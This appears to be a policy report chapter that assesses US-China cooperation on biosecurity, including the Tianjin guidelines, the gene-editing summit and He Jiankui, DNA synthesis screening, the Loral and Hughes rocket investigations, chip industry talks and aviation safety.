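Unofficial talks between American and Chinese scientists have led to ten ethical principles for biologists, a series of meetings on laboratory safety and a 2015 statement on editing human genes. The principles, known as the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, are the most substantial result. Scientists from several countries finished them in 2021 with help from the US and Chinese governments, during a bitter dispute over the origin of Covid-19. But the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never endorsed them, the US government no longer wants them endorsed, and there is little evidence that they have changed how laboratories work. The 2015 statement did not stop a Chinese scientist from creating gene-edited babies, and China made doing so a specific crime only afterwards.

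Biosafety means preventing accidents with dangerous organisms, while biosecurity means preventing their theft or deliberate misuse. The Tianjin guidelines are mainly about biosecurity, but the meetings between the two countries' academies covered both.

### How a Chinese proposal became the Tianjin guidelines

In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that codes of conduct could make scientists more aware of the dangers of misuse. Work on a model code began in 2015, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021). In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a draft to the treaty's review conference, held about every five years. Experts at Tianjin University had written the draft, as three of its scholars recount in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song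 and Zhang, 2021).

The university, the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the treaty's small support office held an international workshop in Tianjin in June 2018. The workshop's title included "Global Community of Shared Future", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who had chaired the treaty's meetings, suggested naming the proposal after Tianjin.

Tianjin University was also working with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre. About 100 experts and officials from the two countries attended their joint symposium in Washington in July 2019, according to *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019) by China's state broadcaster, CGTN. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins opened it by asking how best to balance binding law, guidance and self-governance, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for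 Health Security (2023).

Joint drafting began in January 2021. The two centres brought in the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. They started from the China-Pakistan paper and also drew on the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists and the academies' 2005 biosecurity statement, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers*. About 20 scientists and governance specialists from 15 or 16 countries (Johns Hopkins's accounts differ) discussed the drafts online on 8 April and 26 May. The final text does not include Xi's slogan.

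Both governments were involved throughout. The State Department's Office of Foreign Consequence Management supported the Johns Hopkins work, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* says the drafters kept in "close liaison" with both foreign ministries. A government made the proposal, scientists rewrote it, and the same government took it back to the treaty's members. The foreign scientists probably made it easier for other countries to support a text that began as a Chinese and Pakistani proposal.

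The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines in July 2021, on the 7th according to Wang and colleagues and on the 8th according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021). One of its committees reviewed the text, and its steering committee approved it on behalf of the member academies. That approval does not show that each academy changed its own code, so *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* (Mackby and Katakam, 2023), an article in *Arms Control Today*, overstates the endorsement when it says that more than 140 academies adopted the guidelines.

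Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the guidelines to the treaty's members in Geneva on 2 September. Three weeks later Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the secretary-general in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* to circulate them as a General Assembly document. Circulation publicized the text but gave it no legal force, and other countries did not have to agree to it.

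### What the ten principles mean for a laboratory

The text is about two pages long. The following table condenses it.

| Principle | What scientists or institutions should do |
|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious use |
| Laws and norms | Know and follow national and international rules, including the ban on biological weapons |
| Responsible conduct of research | Prevent misconduct, and remember that research may help someone make a weapon |
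| Respect for research participants | Protect the welfare of people and animals in experiments |
| Research process management | Consider security at every stage, and set up oversight and operating rules |
| Education and training | Train staff at all levels, with regular ethics training for scientists |
| Dissemination of findings | Weigh the benefits of publishing against the possible harm |
| Public engagement | Explain benefits and risks, and correct misunderstandings |
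| Role of institutions | Monitor weak points and keep expertise and equipment from harmful use |
| International cooperation | Share good practice and offer help against biological threats |

A laboratory might want to find out which mutations would help a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Under the guidelines, its scientists should think about misuse before they start, an oversight body should review the risks, and the staff should know the relevant law. Before publishing, the scientists should consider whether the list of mutations would help an attacker. But the guidelines offer no way to decide whether the experiment should go ahead.

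The Tianjin guidelines name no pathogens or experiments that need special approval. By contrast, a 2012 US government policy on research with dangerous applications listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment that required review. The guidelines also set no containment standards, don't cover practical safeguards such as customer screening by companies that make DNA to order, and include no inspections, reporting duties or penalties. One sentence reads "Measures should be taken to prevent the misuse" of biological products and data, but doesn't specify who should take them.

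The drafters wanted principles that institutions in very different countries could adapt. A list of forbidden experiments would have been harder to agree on and would soon have needed updating. But the wording is so general that a laboratory can accept all ten principles without changing how it works.

The guidelines mostly don't cover accidents. Their closing paragraph calls preventing unintentional harm "equally important" but limits the guidelines to deliberate misuse. Both governments could therefore support them in 2021 without taking a position on whether a laboratory accident had started the COVID-19 pandemic.

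### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

China and Pakistan asked the next review conference to endorse the guidelines. They also proposed that members share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report the results to the following conference, which would have produced at least a basic record of who was using the text.

The US government was cautious in public. According to Bugos (2021), in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*, the State Department called the academies' endorsement "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's presentation. In April 2021 the department had reported concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes, and a code for individual scientists could not resolve concerns about a state programme. Even so, the United States argued for endorsing the code at the review conference, which the pandemic had delayed until November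 2022.

The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The draft of 15 December 2022 still encouraged governments to use elements of the guidelines, but the final document of 16 December did not mention them. Delegates could not settle several disputes, including one over Russian allegations about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. They removed several widely supported proposals while seeking consensus, according to independent observer Richard Guthrie's daily report *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023). Neither Guthrie nor Mackby and Katakam identify a country that objected to the guidelines. Li Song publicly regretted their omission.

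The conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and the group's draft report again mentioned the guidelines. By then the US position had changed. In December 2025 the US delegation said it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed these guidelines and mentioned no others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The objection had some basis, since other codes exist, including one the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences issued in 2007. But at the summer 2026 session, the US delegation proposed deleting the whole sentence that referred to the guidelines.

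CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes that August 2026 discussion. Delegates had already weakened the draft's wording from "endorse" to "acknowledge". Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines instead. The Chinese delegation replied that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go.

Guthrie treats the American reversal as an example of how political change at home affects delegations in Geneva. The way China promoted the text may also have contributed. Tianjin University described it as the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and "featuring Chinese solutions". That accurately describes where the proposal came from, but it gave the Americans little reason to treat the text as partly their own.

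The working group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. By late August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. The remaining disputes include trade restrictions and whether verification measures could be legally binding. All the agreed paragraphs are provisional, so the reference to Tianjin could be lost over an unrelated dispute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions whether the August session made enough progress for the group to finish on time.

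### Have laboratories adopted the guidelines?

The drafters have mostly described how the guidelines were distributed. Before the 2022 conference, the InterAcademy Partnership published an appeal in which they reported that the partnership and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology had sent the guidelines to their members, and that team members had spoken at conferences. The guidelines are available in six languages. None of this shows how many institutions have rewritten a code, changed staff training or refused an experiment.

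Shang, Mprah and colleagues surveyed biosecurity education projects in *Key issues in the implementation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (2022) because they thought scientists would not follow a code without understanding its purpose. In a passage quoted by London Metropolitan University, they warned that without effective education "attitudes and awareness will remain largely unchanged".

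The drafters hope to repeat the success of the Hague guidelines, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons commissioned in 2015 and professional associations later included in the training of chemists. That organisation has several hundred staff and runs inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has an annual budget of $1.8 million and a support office for which members approved a fourth employee in 2022. Even after a full endorsement, universities and scientific societies would have had to do most of the work of spreading the biosecurity guidelines.

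The guidelines are a joint text, the second of the five levels of outcome. They are now more than five years old, and diplomats were still negotiating over them after China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024. The text has lasted, but only as a reference for governments and scientific bodies. Nobody has shown that it changed how laboratories work.

### The academies' meetings on laboratory safety

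Since 2015, American and Chinese virologists have discussed emerging infections, laboratory safety and global health security in a separate series of meetings. The US National Academies have organised the series with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) and other Chinese institutions.

The participants met in the United States in January 2018. The fourth workshop was on 8–10 January 2019 at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China, according to Tianjin University (2019), which sent people from its biosafety centre. The organisers then planned a meeting in Kunming, China, for October or November 2019. Their draft plan, the National Academy of Sciences' *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections, Laboratory Safety* (2019), mentions a memorandum between high-security laboratories in Wuhan and Galveston,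 Texas.

There were good practical reasons for such contacts, as China was opening its first laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, and American scientists had decades of experience with such laboratories. But there is little public evidence of what the meetings changed. An agreed procedure or a joint training programme would be easier to assess than a discussion among colleagues.

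Covid-19 made the partners the subject of an international dispute. The Trump administration alleged that the virus might have leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Hua Chunying, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, rejected this and called on the United States to open up one of its own biological laboratories (Clarke and Lam, 2021, *Coronavirus Research in China*). In August 2021 the US intelligence agencies concluded that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they could not agree whether it came from an infected animal or a laboratory incident.

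The meetings continued for a time. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know (2022) published an organiser's email with arrangements for online sessions on Tuesday 13 and Wednesday 14 October. Those dates fell on those weekdays in 2020. The recipients included Raymond Jeanloz, an American geophysicist who also works on nuclear arms control.

The group had looked for such emails while investigating the origin of the pandemic, so once they were published, messages about who would attend a safety meeting became possible evidence in a scandal. The Cox Report had a similar effect on the nuclear laboratories. Scientists who expect their invitations to appear in the press have a reason to stay away, even if they did nothing wrong.

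Early in the pandemic, scientists shared urgent information through personal contacts outside these meetings. On 11 January 2020 the Australia-based virologist Edward Holmes published the virus's genetic sequence on behalf of his Chinese colleague Zhang Yongzhen, which allowed laboratories abroad to start work on tests and vaccines. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

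Later, the US government cut off much of the money for joint work. In 2023 it barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding in China for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or harmful.

Other contacts survived when they dealt with less sensitive subjects. In 2022 the American and Chinese academies were holding joint workshops on sustainability and biodiversity, according to the National Academies' *China-U.S. Scientific Engagement* (2022). Work on the Tianjin guidelines also went ahead in the worst period of the dispute, but it did not require anyone to share virus samples or let foreigners into a laboratory. The National Academies still list the series on infections and laboratory safety as in progress.

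### The gene editing summit and He Jiankui

The 2015 statement on human gene editing is a better test of whether a voluntary statement changes conduct, because one scientist clearly broke it. In April 2015, researchers in Guangzhou reported using CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen point, to edit the genes of human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Many scientists worried that somebody would soon edit embryos meant for pregnancy, which would pass the changes on to later generations.

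The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and the US national academies of sciences and medicine responded by holding an international summit in Washington from 1 to 3 December 2015. Several hundred scientists, lawyers, ethicists and others attended. An organising committee of 12, chaired by the American biologist David Baltimore, wrote the concluding statement. The participants did not vote on it, and it did not bind the academies or their governments.

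The committee supported laboratory research on embryos, as long as nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. It wanted regulators to oversee any such use. It proposed no permanent ban and assigned nobody to decide when the conditions had been met.

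On 25 November 2018, two days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing the virus to his child. The experiment met none of the committee's conditions.

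He Jiankui knew about the international debate and believed he could justify his work within it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials of heritable genome editing might be permissible in future, under strict conditions and for serious diseases. He cited that report in support of his plans. Its conditions were much stricter than he suggested, but the episode shows how an ambitious researcher can treat a statement that trials are not yet permissible as permission to prepare for them.

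Contacts between scientists did not prevent the experiment either. Several American researchers had heard about his plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. Some advised him against the experiment, but none made what they knew public. The 2015 statement included no guidance for scientists who learned that a colleague was about to ignore it.

The statement did help scientists respond afterwards. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost at once, and the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called it irresponsible and contrary to international norms. No other researcher is known to have repeated it in the following years. The statement may be part of the reason, but researchers had also seen what happened to He Jiankui, and many countries already banned the practice.

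Chinese health ministry regulations from 2003 also prohibited the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but the penalties were weak, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues, confirmed the birth of a third gene-edited baby and found that the group had forged ethics documents.

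China's legislature then changed the law. Under the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, medical work and research on human genes and embryos must not endanger health or violate ethics. A Criminal Law amendment that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In July 2024 the science ministry published ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

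The criminal ban covers implantation but not laboratory embryo research, the same distinction the 2015 committee made. That distinction may not have come from the summit, because China's 2003 rules already allowed some embryo research while forbidding implantation. The timing suggests that the scandal caused the change in the law. China left its weak penalties alone for three years after the summit, then strengthened them within about two years of the twins' birth becoming public.

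## What happened when companies dealt with each other directly?

American companies have worked directly with Chinese companies and state bodies on failed rocket launches, synthetic DNA, computer chips and airliner safety. The DNA and aviation contacts led to safety practices that are still in use. Engineers who examined the failed launches probably helped China build more reliable rockets, but the US government accused their employers of illegally helping China's missile programme. Congress made it very hard for anyone to do such work again. The chip companies' talks had no visible effect on export controls, the rules that mattered most to them.

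The results depended heavily on what technical knowledge a company had to reveal. It is hard to explain why a rocket failed without also explaining how to build a better one, whereas a firm can check its own DNA orders without teaching a competitor anything.

### Three failed launches

In the 1990s American satellite makers needed foreign rockets. The US government had planned to launch almost everything on the space shuttle and had let production of ordinary rockets decline, which left a shortage after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. An American launch cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one, according to Lewis Franklin, a retired missile intelligence specialist and aerospace executive who wrote the chapter on missiles and satellites in Johnston and colleagues' Stanford critique of the Cox Report.

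Chinese Long March rockets carrying Hughes satellites failed in December 1992 and January 1995. On 15 February 1996, another Long March, carrying the Intelsat 708 satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, hit a hillside near the launch site, killing six people by the official Chinese count.

Hughes concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch, was too weak for high winter winds. The Chinese rocket builders denied this after the first failure. They added rivets to the fairing but did not follow Hughes's suggestion to strengthen its structure. A launch in August 1994 succeeded, but the next winter launch failed the same way the first had.

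After the 1996 crash, the Chinese accepted responsibility within weeks. They blamed the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the instrument that senses a rocket's movements so that the rocket can steer. The insurance broker for the next launch wanted an outside review of that finding. Wah Lim, a Loral vice president, chaired the committee, which included engineers from Hughes and Daimler-Benz. According to Kan's *China* (2003), a study for the US Congress, four Chinese engineers attended the first meeting, in California, and 22 Chinese participants attended the second, in Beijing. The committee also interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, with no American official present.

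The committee noticed that the Chinese explanation did not fit all the data the rocket had transmitted before it crashed. In its preliminary report, it suggested another possible cause, a failure of the unit's follow-up frame. The report was faxed to China on 10 May 1996, before anyone had asked the State Department for permission. That October the Chinese confirmed that the follow-up frame had failed. In 1998 Loral said publicly that the committee had agreed with the original Chinese explanation, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the report.

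### Why advice about a rocket can improve a missile

China developed its Long March rockets from long-range missiles, and the same state organisations built both. The DF-5, a missile that can reach the United States, also served as the booster for most Long March models. A rocket has to withstand vibration, separate its stages and steer accurately whether it carries a satellite or a warhead. A team that learns to trace a steering fault in flight data can use the same skill on a missile.

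A Pentagon assessment in December 1998 found that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the fairing. Hughes had also helped them improve their "coupled loads analysis", which predicts how a rocket and its cargo shake each other in flight. The assessment concluded that this help could contribute to China's missiles but probably did not change the military balance. It did not examine whether China had used the information for missiles. Kan reports that an earlier classified Pentagon study concluded that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of Chinese nuclear missiles, while the CIA's analysts saw no proliferation concern at the time.

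Franklin attacked the technical case on several grounds:

- Missiles do not need the wide fairing that protects a large satellite, as the Cox Report itself admitted.
- The Cox committee thought China could adapt the Long March guidance unit for a missile launched from a truck. But such a missile accelerates harder and has to endure being driven around, so it needs a different design.
- Chinese engineers had already considered the follow-up frame and would probably have returned to it, because their first explanation did not match the flight data. A US government review in July 1998 said only that the committee's report may have helped them find the fault sooner.

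These are good arguments against the claim that China copied a particular part or correction into its missiles, but weaker ones against the claim that it learned a method. The Stanford critique concedes that Chinese engineers may have benefited most from seeing an example of rigorous fault analysis and quality control, and that this could help with future missiles as well as launchers.

China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. Foreign advice may have contributed, but after three public failures the Chinese had strong reasons to improve without it. Most of the changes they reported before the next Loral launch were stricter design reviews, testing and quality control, so it is hard to tell which ones they learned from the Americans and which they would have made alone.

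### Charges, settlements and a stricter law

The government charged the companies with giving "defense services" without a licence, which did not require proof that a missile had improved. In its settlement with the U.S. Department of State, Loral accepted that the government can control such help even when all the information behind it is public. An engineer can therefore break the law by using textbook knowledge to advise a foreign rocket builder.

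The State Department brought 64 counts against Loral, according to *Meeting Will Seek Backing for Code of Conduct on Missile Controls*, a report in the trade newsletter WTTL. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) alleged that the company had enabled China to improve its missile guidance. Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges. Lim agreed to a separate $100,000 fine, half of it suspended.

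Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, faced 123 charges. They settled in March 2003, according to a U.S. State Department statement. The commonly quoted fines are $14 million for Loral, which counts only cash, and $32 million for Hughes and Boeing, which also includes money for better compliance, so the two figures are not comparable.

| Company | Cash | Spending on compliance | Total |
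|---|---|---|---|
| Loral, January 2002 | $14 million | $6 million | $20 million |
| Hughes and Boeing, March 2003 | $20 million | $12 million | $32 million |

The Justice Department had by then dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes. The companies' best defence was that the rules had been confusing. In 1995, without consulting the State Department or the Pentagon, a Commerce Department licensing officer let Hughes give its failure report to the Chinese. The Cox Report, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, found that the officer should not have allowed it, and Hughes faced charges despite the approval.

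A spokesman was asked about the insurers' demands in the U.S. *State Department Daily Press Briefing* (2003). He said that companies had to follow their licences and that a US-China agreement on launches prohibited any help in improving the rocket.

Congress tightened the law in October 1998, before the Cox committee finished its work. *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses back to the State Department's munitions list. Americans now needed a State Department licence to help investigate any failed foreign launch of an American satellite. Pentagon officials had to monitor the investigation, and companies had to notify the Pentagon before every meeting with the foreign launch provider.

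The law exempted launches by NATO members and other major allies from the new monitoring, but Franklin found that the State Department applied the licensing rules to allies too. University research satellites also came under the munitions rules. Stanford withdrew from an international project because of them, and the University of California, Berkeley, began registering as a munitions contractor. Franklin predicted that European manufacturers would take business from American ones, and some foreign companies now advertise products that are not subject to American arms export rules.

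In 2013 Congress let the president move satellites back to the civilian list. According to Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls*, the same law barred exporting them to China or launching them there without a presidential waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) still requires a licence for failure investigations. The White House ordered another update of space export rules in August 2026, but CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* describes it as an opening to allies and partners. The engineers' contacts with China ended more than twenty years ago, and the restrictions that followed are their most lasting result.

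### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence of letters over the internet and receives the molecule by post. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but someone could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC, recounts how a reporter from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006.

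Five large producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. One of them was GenScript, which has its main production base in Nanjing. The founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, listed five parts of a common procedure. In practice an order goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the whole sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and with large public gene databases.
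2. If the closest match is a dangerous organism, a specialist examines the order.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. It refuses suspicious orders and may report them to the authorities.
5. It keeps a record of the order.

Harmless bacteria share many genes with harmful ones, so a match does not always mean danger, and a specialist has to judge what the ordered piece does. The customer's identity also matters, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger.

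BGI's gene synthesis company was probably the first Chinese-owned member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium (2017) announced the company's entry along with those of Bioneer, a South Korean firm, and a laboratory at the University of Edinburgh. It had 23 members by 2022. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, still lists BGI and GenScript as members.

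### How the protocol changed

The consortium revised its protocol in 2017. Members now promised not to make any sequence whose best match was the smallpox virus, according to *Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019). The consortium also developed a longer admission process to help new members build a screening system.

A third version followed in 2024. The US health department had widened its own voluntary guidance the year before. Its 2010 guidance covered double-stranded DNA and used a screening length of 200 letters. The 2023 guidance also covered other kinds of synthetic genetic material and recommended screening pieces as short as 50 letters, starting in October 2026. Short pieces matter because a skilled person can join them into a longer sequence, but screening them produces more false alarms.

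Members have also worked on testing their screening tools. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype set of sequences for comparing screening software, which was hard to construct because experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous. EBRC found that the consortium required companies to demonstrate their screening when they joined but not afterward, a weakness that regular tests would address.

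The system's larger weakness is that companies can ignore it. Neither China nor the United States has a general law requiring them to screen. Many large producers screen by choice, and the consortium's members account for most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, but the remaining producers have made no such commitment to the consortium. Companies in China apply lower standards to domestic orders than to international ones, according to *Governance of Dual use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025) by Weiwen Zhang, a Tianjin University professor who worked on the Tianjin guidelines. Zhang adds that Chinese companies rely too much on the customer's identity, have thin profit margins and worry about the cost of compulsory screening. His findings concern the industry as a whole and do not show how BGI or GenScript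 treats domestic orders.

The gap between domestic and international orders suggests that foreign customers and governments have influenced Chinese practice more than the consortium's principles have. If so, Washington has some influence over Chinese screening, but only while Chinese companies can sell in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) supports a bill that would require screening by all companies selling there, including Chinese ones.

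Other American laws tend to have the opposite effect. The 2026 defence act included the BIOSECURE Act, according to Fenwick's *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026*. It restricts federal business with biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern. BGI has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since 2022. A company that loses its American customers has less reason to follow a standard those customers care about.

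Many producers want a law too. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a company executive calls for national standards and penalties. Screening costs money, so responsible companies are at a disadvantage against rivals that skip it. In 2024 the US government tried a milder approach and told federally funded researchers to buy only from producers that declared they followed its screening framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* names 19 companies that made the declaration, including GenScript's American company but no company based in mainland China. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework.

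The protocol is at level 3 on this report's scale, a joint text that changed practice. It has lasted for 17 years, and the consortium's Chinese members stayed through the trade war and the dispute over Covid-19. The consortium clearly caused the change, because its companies wrote the protocol and apply it themselves. Nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented, if any.

### The chip associations' working group

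On 11 March 2021 the US and Chinese semiconductor industry associations announced a working group on technology and trade restrictions. Washington had cut Huawei and other Chinese companies off from much American technology, and American chipmakers were losing sales. Six weeks earlier the US association had asked President Biden to reconsider the restrictions, according to Caixin's *U.S. Chip Group Calls for Rethink of Trump-Era China Prohibitions* (2021).

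The Chinese and American semiconductor associations would each send ten members to the working group's two meetings a year. The Chinese association said the group would exchange information on export controls, supply chain security, encryption and trade restrictions (Phate Zhang, 2021, *China, US semiconductor associations set up working group to build trust*). It also expected the group to work out policy proposals. The American association told the South China Morning Post that the group would share public information about general trade matters and was not about easing export controls.

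The two descriptions made a joint result unlikely. Shine's *China-US semiconductor working group launched* suggested that the group might ease US bans on Chinese companies if it worked well, but the Americans had already ruled that out. The associations had not set a date for the first meeting when they announced the group, and it seems to have produced no joint proposal since.

By January 2022 the American association was asking Washington to coordinate its export controls with other countries, according to WorldECR's *US semiconductor association calls for international cooperation on export controls* (2022). This made commercial sense, because foreign competitors can take the sales when only the United States applies a control. But the Chinese association wanted nearly the opposite. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.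 The Chinese association called the move "arbitrary", Deng reported in the same Hong Kong newspaper.

### The World Semiconductor Council

The two associations also meet in an older body, the World Semiconductor Council. It grew out of a 1996 settlement of trade disputes between the United States and Japan, and the Chinese association joined in 2006. The other members represent the industries of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The council makes recommendations to an annual meeting of governments on matters such as tariffs, counterfeit chips and environmental rules.

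The council's clearest practical success was a 1999 agreement to cut members' factory emissions of perfluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to at least 10 per cent below mid-1990s levels by 2010. The members cut these emissions by about a third. Each company could make its own changes, and every member could measure the result. The Chinese association had not yet joined when the council set the target.

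The council did address one kind of security rule, on encryption. Its members agreed on principles asking governments not to impose special technical requirements or approvals on ordinary commercial products that contain it. The principles covered rules inside each country, including Chinese rules that made foreign products harder to sell, but not US export controls.

The Chinese association has mainly cited the council to argue against export controls. TechNode's *China Semiconductor Industry Association says US sanctions could destroy industry* (2023) covered the association's February 2023 protest against reported controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and noted that it was a member of the council. After further American controls in December 2024, the association urged Washington to "return to the spirit of the WSC charter", in a translation by CSET (2024), a research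 centre at Georgetown University. But governments never signed that charter, and the American association could not have changed the controls even if it had agreed.

### Making flying safer

Boeing has sold airliners to China since 1972. Three crashes in China between July 1992 and June 1994, one of them involving a Boeing aircraft, killed about 400 people. A crash can damage an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator no matter who is at fault, so Boeing and other American companies helped train Chinese pilots, mechanics and managers, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised China's civil aviation regulator.

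In 2004 the FAA, the US Trade and Development Agency and American companies including Boeing and Honeywell set up the US-China Aviation Cooperation Program to work with the Chinese regulator. The programme trained Chinese officials and worked on subjects such as air traffic management and airline safety systems. It was also a way to sell aircraft and equipment, and the Trade and Development Agency's job is to finance projects that may lead to American exports. Because regulators from both countries took part, the programme was closer to official cooperation than the gene synthesis consortium is.

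The two governments agreed in 1991 on how to approve each other's aircraft and parts, signed a broader aviation safety agreement in 2005 and added detailed procedures in 2017. These agreements let each regulator rely on some of the other's checks, and they are binding, which puts them at level 5. The programme began a year before the 2005 agreement, but the regulators had been working together long before that, so the programme probably did more to help them carry out the agreements than to bring them about.

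Neither regulator has to accept the other's judgement. The FAA observed China's certification of the ARJ21, a regional jet, but did not certify the aircraft. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model two days before the United States did. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023, about two years after US airlines. The trade war may have prolonged the grounding, but China's initial decision to ground the model was sound, and most other countries quickly did the same.

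Chinese airlines had no major fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022, while traffic grew enormously. American help was only one reason. The airlines also bought newer aircraft, and the Chinese regulator could order an airline to stop growing or close a route. Still, the results are easier to measure than those of most of the nuclear and biosecurity talks, because crashes can be counted.

When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022 and killed 132 people, American investigators went to China with advisers from Boeing. International civil aviation rules entitle the country where an aircraft was designed or built to take part in the investigation and bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. Loral's engineers had no such protection when they examined a Chinese rocket that closely resembled a missile. Boeing's engineers were also examining their own company's aircraft,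 a type that thousands of people in other countries were still flying on.

### Export controls, competition law and state ownership

Export controls restrict company talks most when the remedy for a hazard is itself sensitive. Both countries wanted to stop Long March rockets from exploding, and the satellite owners and insurers wanted it even more. That did not help Loral and Hughes, because making the rockets safer also meant improving missiles. DNA companies can avoid much of this difficulty because they agree on what to check and whom to refuse, without having to explain how to make a pathogen. But even they have to be careful with a detailed list of dangerous sequences, which could also help an attacker.

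Competition law imposes different limits. American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, and an agreement among them to refuse a customer can count as an illegal boycott. For this reason, competition lawyers attend the World Semiconductor Council's meetings. The law leaves room for safety standards, especially if each company decides for itself whether to make a sale, as companies do under the gene synthesis protocol. The drawback is that a customer refused by one company can try another, which may not know about the refusal. None of the four channels ended because of competition law, though it gave the companies a good reason to keep their agendas narrow.

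State ownership affects what a Chinese partner can promise. The Chinese rocket builders were part of the state's missile industry, so Loral could not advise the commercial business without advising the military one. The Chinese chip association had 774 member companies in 2021, but the state backed it, and it was unlikely to depart from Beijing's view of export controls. State control also had advantages in aviation, because once the Chinese regulator accepted a safety rule, it could impose the rule on every airline, most of which the state owned.

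American companies also depend on their government, because they need its licences. In spring 2025 Beijing reportedly told Chinese airlines to stop accepting Boeing aircraft, and Washington suspended licences for engine technology bound for China's state-owned aircraft maker. Both governments relented within months, and the aviation safety agreements stayed in force throughout.

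## Did unofficial cyber talks lead to the 2015 agreement on commercial theft?

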